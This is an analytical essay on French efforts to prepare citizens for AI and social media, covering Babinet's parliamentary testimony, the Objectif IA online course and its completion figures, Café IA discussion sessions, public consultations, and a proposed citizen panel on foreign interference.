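The 2017 group wanted students to learn to use the internet responsibly and think critically about it from their first year at university, though most have been online for years by then. In June 2025 Marie-Laure Denis, president of the data protection authority CNIL, told a parliamentary inquiry that 45% of French 11- and 12-year-olds appeared to be on TikTok, which has a minimum age of 13.

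Babinet testified to the same inquiry on the same day, 2 June, as co-president of CNNum. According to its minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs* (2025), the rapporteur, Laure Miller, asked about digital education, which she found scattered among too many organisations. Babinet did not say whether one of them should take charge. He recalled that schools had already tried to teach "netiquette", a code of good conduct online, in the 2000s, and said the challenge remained. He thought platforms and generative AI change so fast that people need very flexible knowledge, which does not suit the way the education ministry works. He preferred public discussion and cited Café IA.

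The diagnosis is fair for lessons about a particular app, which may be out of date before the textbook is printed, but it is less convincing for the principles behind such apps. Advertising businesses, from television to TikTok, earn more when their users stay longer, and a teacher can explain that without knowing TikTok's latest features.

Understanding algorithms may not be enough, however. Denis reported that teenagers understand them better and better, but not all of the risks. Two thirds of the TikTok users the CNIL interviewed felt trapped by the app and would have preferred another, but leaving would have hurt them socially.

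Miller asked Babinet about banning social networks for children under 15 or 16. Babinet said that small children should use screens only under supervision, and that one could consider a ban up to the age of six. He opposed a limit of 15 because it would suggest that the networks are harmless after that age. He compared it to saying that cigarettes are dangerous only before 15, even though they kill people long after that age.

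Miller used the comparison against him, asking why France could not do both here, since it warns everyone about tobacco and also forbids it to the young. Babinet answered that the public is too easily satisfied with a ban and would stop there, thinking that everything else was acceptable. This is a guess about politics, and tobacco is a poor example for it, since the ban on sales to minors did not end the campaigns aimed at adults. Arthur Delaporte, the inquiry's chair, gave Babinet better support by noting that some of the young people who had killed themselves were 16. A limit of 15 would not have covered them, though it might still protect younger children.

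Babinet also wanted parents to look at their own habits. Citing studies he did not name, he said that children's biggest concern about social networks is how much time their parents spend on them.

Babinet wanted to make companies give people their personal data in a form anyone can use, rather than expect users to make up for bad design by learning more. He complained that Meta provides the data in a compressed file that people cannot use without coding expertise or special tools.

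## Public understanding of AI, by course and by discussion

Preparing citizens for AI can mean teaching them how it works, giving them a say in how others use it, or helping them protect public debate from manipulation. Success at one does not guarantee the others, since a person can understand machine learning but have no influence over the software that assigns university places, or have that influence and still share a faked video. Babinet has worked on all three. He helped check an online course, co-chaired the council that launched Café IA, and told deputies in June 2025 that Café IA participants might one day help identify foreign interference.

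### A course for one French person in a hundred

In October 2019 President Macron set the goal of training 1% of the French in the issues AI raises. The course Objectif IA opened on 2 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. According to Institut Montaigne's launch press release, *L’IA pour tous, depuis chez soi* (2020), anyone could take it on a phone or computer in under six hours, with no prior knowledge, and earn a certificate. The organisers wanted more than 650,000 people to take it that year.

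According to the release's headline, 190,000 people had already enrolled, but according to the text below it, companies and public bodies had only pledged to train 190,000 of their staff. La Poste alone pledged to train 25,000.

Anna Choury, a mathematician, and Benjamin Ejzenberg, a consultant, wrote the course, and Babinet was one of twelve experts who validated it. The release called the experts' committee independent, but two of its members had ties to organisations that had launched the course. Babinet advised Institut Montaigne, and Tanya Perelmuter worked for Fondation Abeona. Babinet's role shows that he thought a short general introduction worth endorsing.

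Ten months later, 110,000 people had started the course and 67,000 had finished it, according to Institut Montaigne's *Dossier sur l'initiative Objectif IA* (2021). A completion rate of about 60% is very high for a free online course, since Babinet and Rizzo put the average below 25%. But the number of finishers was only a tenth of the target, which by then was 670,000 with no deadline.

Much of the success came from one employer, the gendarmerie, the military force that polices rural France. It put the course on its own training platform in October 2020 and promised to train 100,000 people in two years. By late January, 65,000 gendarmes had enrolled and 56,000 had their certificates. The dossier doesn't specify whether the national totals include them, but they probably do. If they were extra, enrolment would have reached 175,000 by late January, but *Destination AI* (Perelmuter and Rignell,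 2021) counted 130,000 learners in late March and listed police officers among them.

If these totals include the gendarmes, about 45,000 other people had started the course and 11,000, or roughly one in four, had finished. That is close to the average completion rate Babinet and Rizzo gave. In that case, the course was no better than others at keeping people to the end, and its higher overall completion rate came from the gendarmerie wanting its staff to take it. This is useful for planning similar campaigns, but gives less reason to hope that the general public will take the course unprompted.

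Finland had tried the same thing two years earlier with Elements of AI, a course by the University of Helsinki and the consultancy Reaktor. Ten months after launch, 150,000 people had enrolled, far more than 1% of Finns, but the designers estimated that only a tenth of them finished. Some of those 15,000 did not live in Finland, because the course was also available in English. A government can therefore meet a 1% target or miss it badly, depending on whether it counts enrolments or completions.

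Neither number measures understanding. Institut Montaigne gave each participating organisation its own link to the course, which it could use to count clicks, enrolments and certificates. To find out what people had learned, it would have had to test them before the course and again some months afterwards, preferably alongside colleagues who had not taken it.

### Knowledge and trust

In their article, Perelmuter and Rignell launched the course in English as Destination AI, with the new aim of reaching more than 1% of the world's population. They argued that people who know how AI works can use it better at work and can also contest its use, for instance an algorithm's part in a hiring decision. They also wrote that "trust in AI technology should be our primary goal" and that fear comes from ignorance.

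These aims can conflict. The same article warns that a health provider might sell a patient's medical history to a future employer, and that badly designed algorithms can learn racism and sexism. A reader who had never thought about either now has a good reason to be afraid. If the course works, its students should trust some systems more and others less. An organiser who wants trust above all will be tempted to count any loss of trust as a failure. The temptation is greater because the 78 organisations that agreed to spread Objectif IA included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

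The syllabus was more balanced than the slogan. In late 2022 the partners offered Destination AI with UNESCO, in French and English. ActuIA's *Destination AI, a free online course to understand and demystify AI* described twelve modules that start with everyday examples and what AI is not, then cover its effects on work and society, and end with machine learning and the stages of an AI project. The speakers included the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. Russell has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, and LeCun thinks such fears are overblown, so students could at least encounter both views.

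Even after a perfect course, a student who wants to contest a hiring decision may understand how the algorithm ranked her and still have nobody to complain to. She also needs rights, and some influence over how organisations use these systems.

### From hopes for the internet to a tour of France

Under Babinet and Mercadal-Delasalles, the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) took up the question of influence. In February 2022 it published *Civilisation numérique*, a short book about how early hopes for the internet had turned into disenchantment. Many of the council's members had expected open networks to spread democracy. According to the book, that hope seemed to vanish for millions of people in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance.

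The council did not reject everything the early enthusiasts believed, but it argued that the freedom they cherished, without rules, had also let powerful companies take over. The jurist Alain Supiot offered the council a comparison with artificial lighting. Once factories could run at night, employers worked people beyond their strength, and labour law grew out of the conflicts that followed. The council wanted the public to debate digital technology in the same spirit and decide what kind of society it should serve.

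It then went looking for that debate. Its members had been visiting researchers, teachers and local officials since September 2021, and in May 2022 its staff began writing to community centres, holiday camps and festivals under the subject line "On vient chez vous ?" ("Shall we come to you?"). *Itinéraires numériques*, by Manenti and Magnes, reports more than fifty trips over the following year, to about one place a week. People discussed online violence in Sainte-Foy-la-Grande and artistic creation in Avignon. In Mulhouse, a participant in a debate on children and screens said he was "assez terrifié" (fairly terrified) of what these tools would do to his children's future.

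Manenti and Magnes present the project as an exercise in listening and make no claim to scientific rigour. Their one general conclusion is that the French have a great appetite for debating technology. This is the claim for which their method provides the weakest support, because they mostly visited places that had answered the email. The visits are better evidence of what worries people. Much of that worry concerned family life and access to public services, which a course on machine learning would barely cover.

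In one of their interviews, Nicolas Roussel, who directs Inria's Bordeaux centre, said that specialists dislike hearing "ton truc, je n'en veux pas" (I don't want your thing), but that it doesn't matter if they do. His standard, which also applies to everything that came later, was whether a tool met a collective need, and the answer might be to use no digital tool at all.

### How a Café IA works

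Babinet also sat on the government's AI commission, which called in March 2024 for a national effort to train the public and sustain public debate about AI. Two months later, President Macron asked CNNum to create Café IA, modelled on science and philosophy cafés, according to DRAAF Bretagne, the state's agricultural office in Brittany. The office has also explained to schools how to run a Café IA.

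The organiser first chooses an angle, such as how pupils use AI, and decides whether to invite pupils, parents, teachers or a mixture. The organiser sets the chairs in a circle or a U and provides something to eat if possible. Someone then shows a short video or asks a question, and the participants talk for 45 to 90 minutes. The Académie de Paris, the capital's school authority, tells organisers that the purpose is to bring out questions, fears and wishes. Expert trainers are to answer the questions later, where answers exist.

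This division of labour makes it possible to hold a Café IA almost anywhere, since a librarian or a teacher can lead one without being an expert, but it also means that false beliefs can go unchallenged. If a parent tells twenty people that a detector can prove a pupil cheated, and the expert never comes, they may go home believing it. Roussel seems aware of the danger. In the Conseil national du numérique's *Comment organiser des Cafés IA grand public ?*, he advises facilitators to train beforehand with free online courses, and to hold some sessions behind closed doors so that people can speak without fear of judgement. A course like Objectif IA may do more good than its completion figures suggest, because one well-prepared facilitator can help many people who would never take a six-hour online course.

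Many of the facilitators are *conseillers numériques*, advisers who help the public with digital tools. In spring 2025 ANCT, the national agency for local development, sent these advisers a newsletter inviting them to register their discussions. It also invited them to join a separate project by the association Latitudes, which planned to start debates about AI at markets in 100 communes.

The format outlasted CNNum. For one session, the charity APF France handicap proposed discussing how to tell AI-made content from human work. ANCT's *Les actualités du dispositif Conseiller numérique* (2026) reported in February that more than a thousand people had taken the training to lead a Café IA. That figure counts trained facilitators, who may have led many sessions or none. The same newsletter announced a new module on helping people use AI, in which advisers try out tools that generate text, images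 and video. The module is no doubt useful, but learning to use these tools is different from discussing whether people want them.

### Having a say

Jean Cattan, secretary general of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), described Café IA in more political terms. On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit, the council held a public morning event with the CESE, the assembly that advises the government and represents unions, employers and associations. In the council's transcript, *IA : la voie citoyenne*, Cattan presents the event as an extension of the cafés and says citizens, employees and users of public services should have influence over decisions made by computers.

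Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, praised the cafés at the same event for a somewhat different reason. She said France could not lead in AI unless its people used it, and that they would not use it if it frightened them. She also called AI a democratic question. A minister can reasonably want both adoption and debate, but the two can conflict. If a town discussed an AI system for its benefits office and decided against it, the discussion would meet Roussel's standard without leading to the adoption Chappaz wanted.

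A Café IA has no decision to make, so it cannot reject a system. The city of Paris came closer to giving residents a decision. It heard more than fifty experts between March and September 2024, consulted the public in the autumn and brought together over 700 people in January 2025. By the time of the CESE event, two priorities had emerged: training for staff and residents, and a system of checks on the city's AI projects. Each project would be assessed before it starts, and civil society would have a role in following it. If the city adopted these checks, residents would have a place to object.

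Larger consultations reach more people, but a government learns less from them. Before the summit, more than 11,000 people took part in a consultation that CNNum organised with the civic platform Make.org and others. Most wanted AI to assist human decisions and never replace them. Axel Dauchez, Make.org's president, was surprised that experts and ordinary participants agreed so often. But people easily agree on principles this broad. The disagreements start with cases where a human formally makes the decision, such as when an official with 200 files to read in a day approves whatever the software recommends.

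The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, CNNum's successor, declared public understanding the main guiding principle of its method. It opened an online consultation in December 2025, and 6,122 people had answered by mid-January, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique (2026). The council can only advise, but it promised to base its 2026 opinions on the results, which gives participants some influence over its agenda.

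### A citizen "Swiss army"

By June 2025 Babinet was asking much more of Café IA. At the round table where he admitted he had been wrong about the internet and democracy, he explained why he had changed his mind. He blamed the platforms' dependence on advertising and cited unnamed Stanford studies in which hateful remarks spread six to eight times as far as reasoned ones. He said that Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of staff, had seen that such tools could destabilise a country cheaply, and that bots were taking over from the people who had run the first campaigns by hand.

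Babinet gave the deputies a recent example from his own experience. Two days earlier, at the TikTok inquiry, he had said that democracy could not survive social networks "en l'état" (as they stand). Trolls took the sentence out of context, he said, and thousands of angry comments accused him of opposing democracy.

Babinet thought that if the government or one of its agencies decided what counts as foreign interference, people at home and abroad would accuse it of interfering itself. He proposed that Café IA grow, in the long term, into a kind of "armée suisse" (Swiss army) between the government and the population. Its members would sort interference from ordinary speech on behalf of the public. He thought this was the only way of handling information that citizens would accept as impartial.

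Besides the citizen army, he wanted heavier fines for platforms, a bigger budget for Viginum (the state service that watches for foreign digital interference), and a right for users to choose the algorithm that ranks what they see, as Mastodon and Bluesky allow. He did not explain who would join the citizen army or how.

If the interference panel recruited from the cafés, it would get volunteers with time and an interest in the subject. Some would also have a cause, and a foreign service could send its own people to an open meeting. Drawing members by lot would make this much harder. The CESE had already included citizens chosen by lot in its temporary commission on AI. One of them, Martine D., said at the February event that she had been somewhat apprehensive at first, and that she had learned a great deal from hearing witnesses and sharing experience. Her experience resembles jury service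 more than a café discussion, and the panel would probably also need to be small, hear evidence and have plenty of time.

The panel would need the evidence most of all, because people cannot tell from a post who paid for it. Michel Herbillon, a conservative deputy, reminded the hearing that hackers had stolen and published documents from Macron's campaign in 2017. France officially blamed Russian military intelligence only in April 2025. Citizens could have discussed the documents throughout those eight years without learning who stole them. They could judge whether a text was false or misleading, but that would not show whether a foreign campaign was behind it, because such campaigns can spread true documents and French voters can spread lies on their own. To identify a foreign campaign, the panel would depend on Viginum or the intelligence services, which are part of the state whose word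 Babinet expected people to doubt.

Laurent Guimier, a journalist and media executive, spoke next. He would not say whether journalists were, or would become, this Swiss army, but he insisted that the press had always stood between institutions and citizens. Journalists know how to check a source and routinely publish their reasons, so they could supply some of what a citizen panel lacks. Guimier admitted, however, that the line between news and propaganda had disappeared, and that he now accepted the idea of a body that could judge and even punish journalists' conduct, which he had long opposed. When he suggested public alerts about false news, modelled on France's alerts for kidnapped children, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou replied that people would spend their days receiving them.

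The scheme was meant to build trust, and the hearing was an early test of that. Babinet had complained that Twitter showed him only far-right content, although he is not on the far right, and that the company would not explain why. He was making a point about secret algorithms, but Michel Guiniot, of the Rassemblement National, took it as an insult to millions of voters. Guiniot rejected the far-right label for himself, said Babinet's politics did not interest him, and told him to stand for election if he wanted to share them.

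Guiniot's answer did not address the complaint about the algorithm, and Babinet was entitled to describe what he saw on his own screen. But a citizen panel would have to describe such things constantly, often during an election campaign. If Babinet could lose one deputy's confidence within minutes over a single word, a panel would need more than good intentions to keep everyone's. It could publish its evidence, let the accused respond, and act only when members with opposing political views agreed. That last rule would leave many cases undecided, but this may be acceptable.

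Café IA began at a president's request, in a council whose members the prime minister appointed. A body with that history can host a conversation about homework without much suspicion, but it would face much more when ruling on a rival party's supporters. Vincent Champain, who chairs the think tank Observatoire du long terme, liked the cafés as a way to inform the public. But he said of a state-run social network that nobody wants to talk inside "une sorte de café d'État" (a sort of state café), and that the opposition would denounce any national labelling of the media as thought control.

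Later in the hearing, Babinet widened the army's duties to include finding faults in public digital services and correcting bias in the state's algorithms. He mentioned the distrust around Parcoursup, the platform that allocates places in higher education. This is a much better task for citizens. Pupils and parents know how the system affected them, independent programmers can examine whatever code the state publishes, and nobody needs secret intelligence to show that a rule treats two similar applicants differently. Independence from the government matters here because the software under examination is the government's own. Associations such as the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, whose representatives had spoken at the CESE in February, already do related work.
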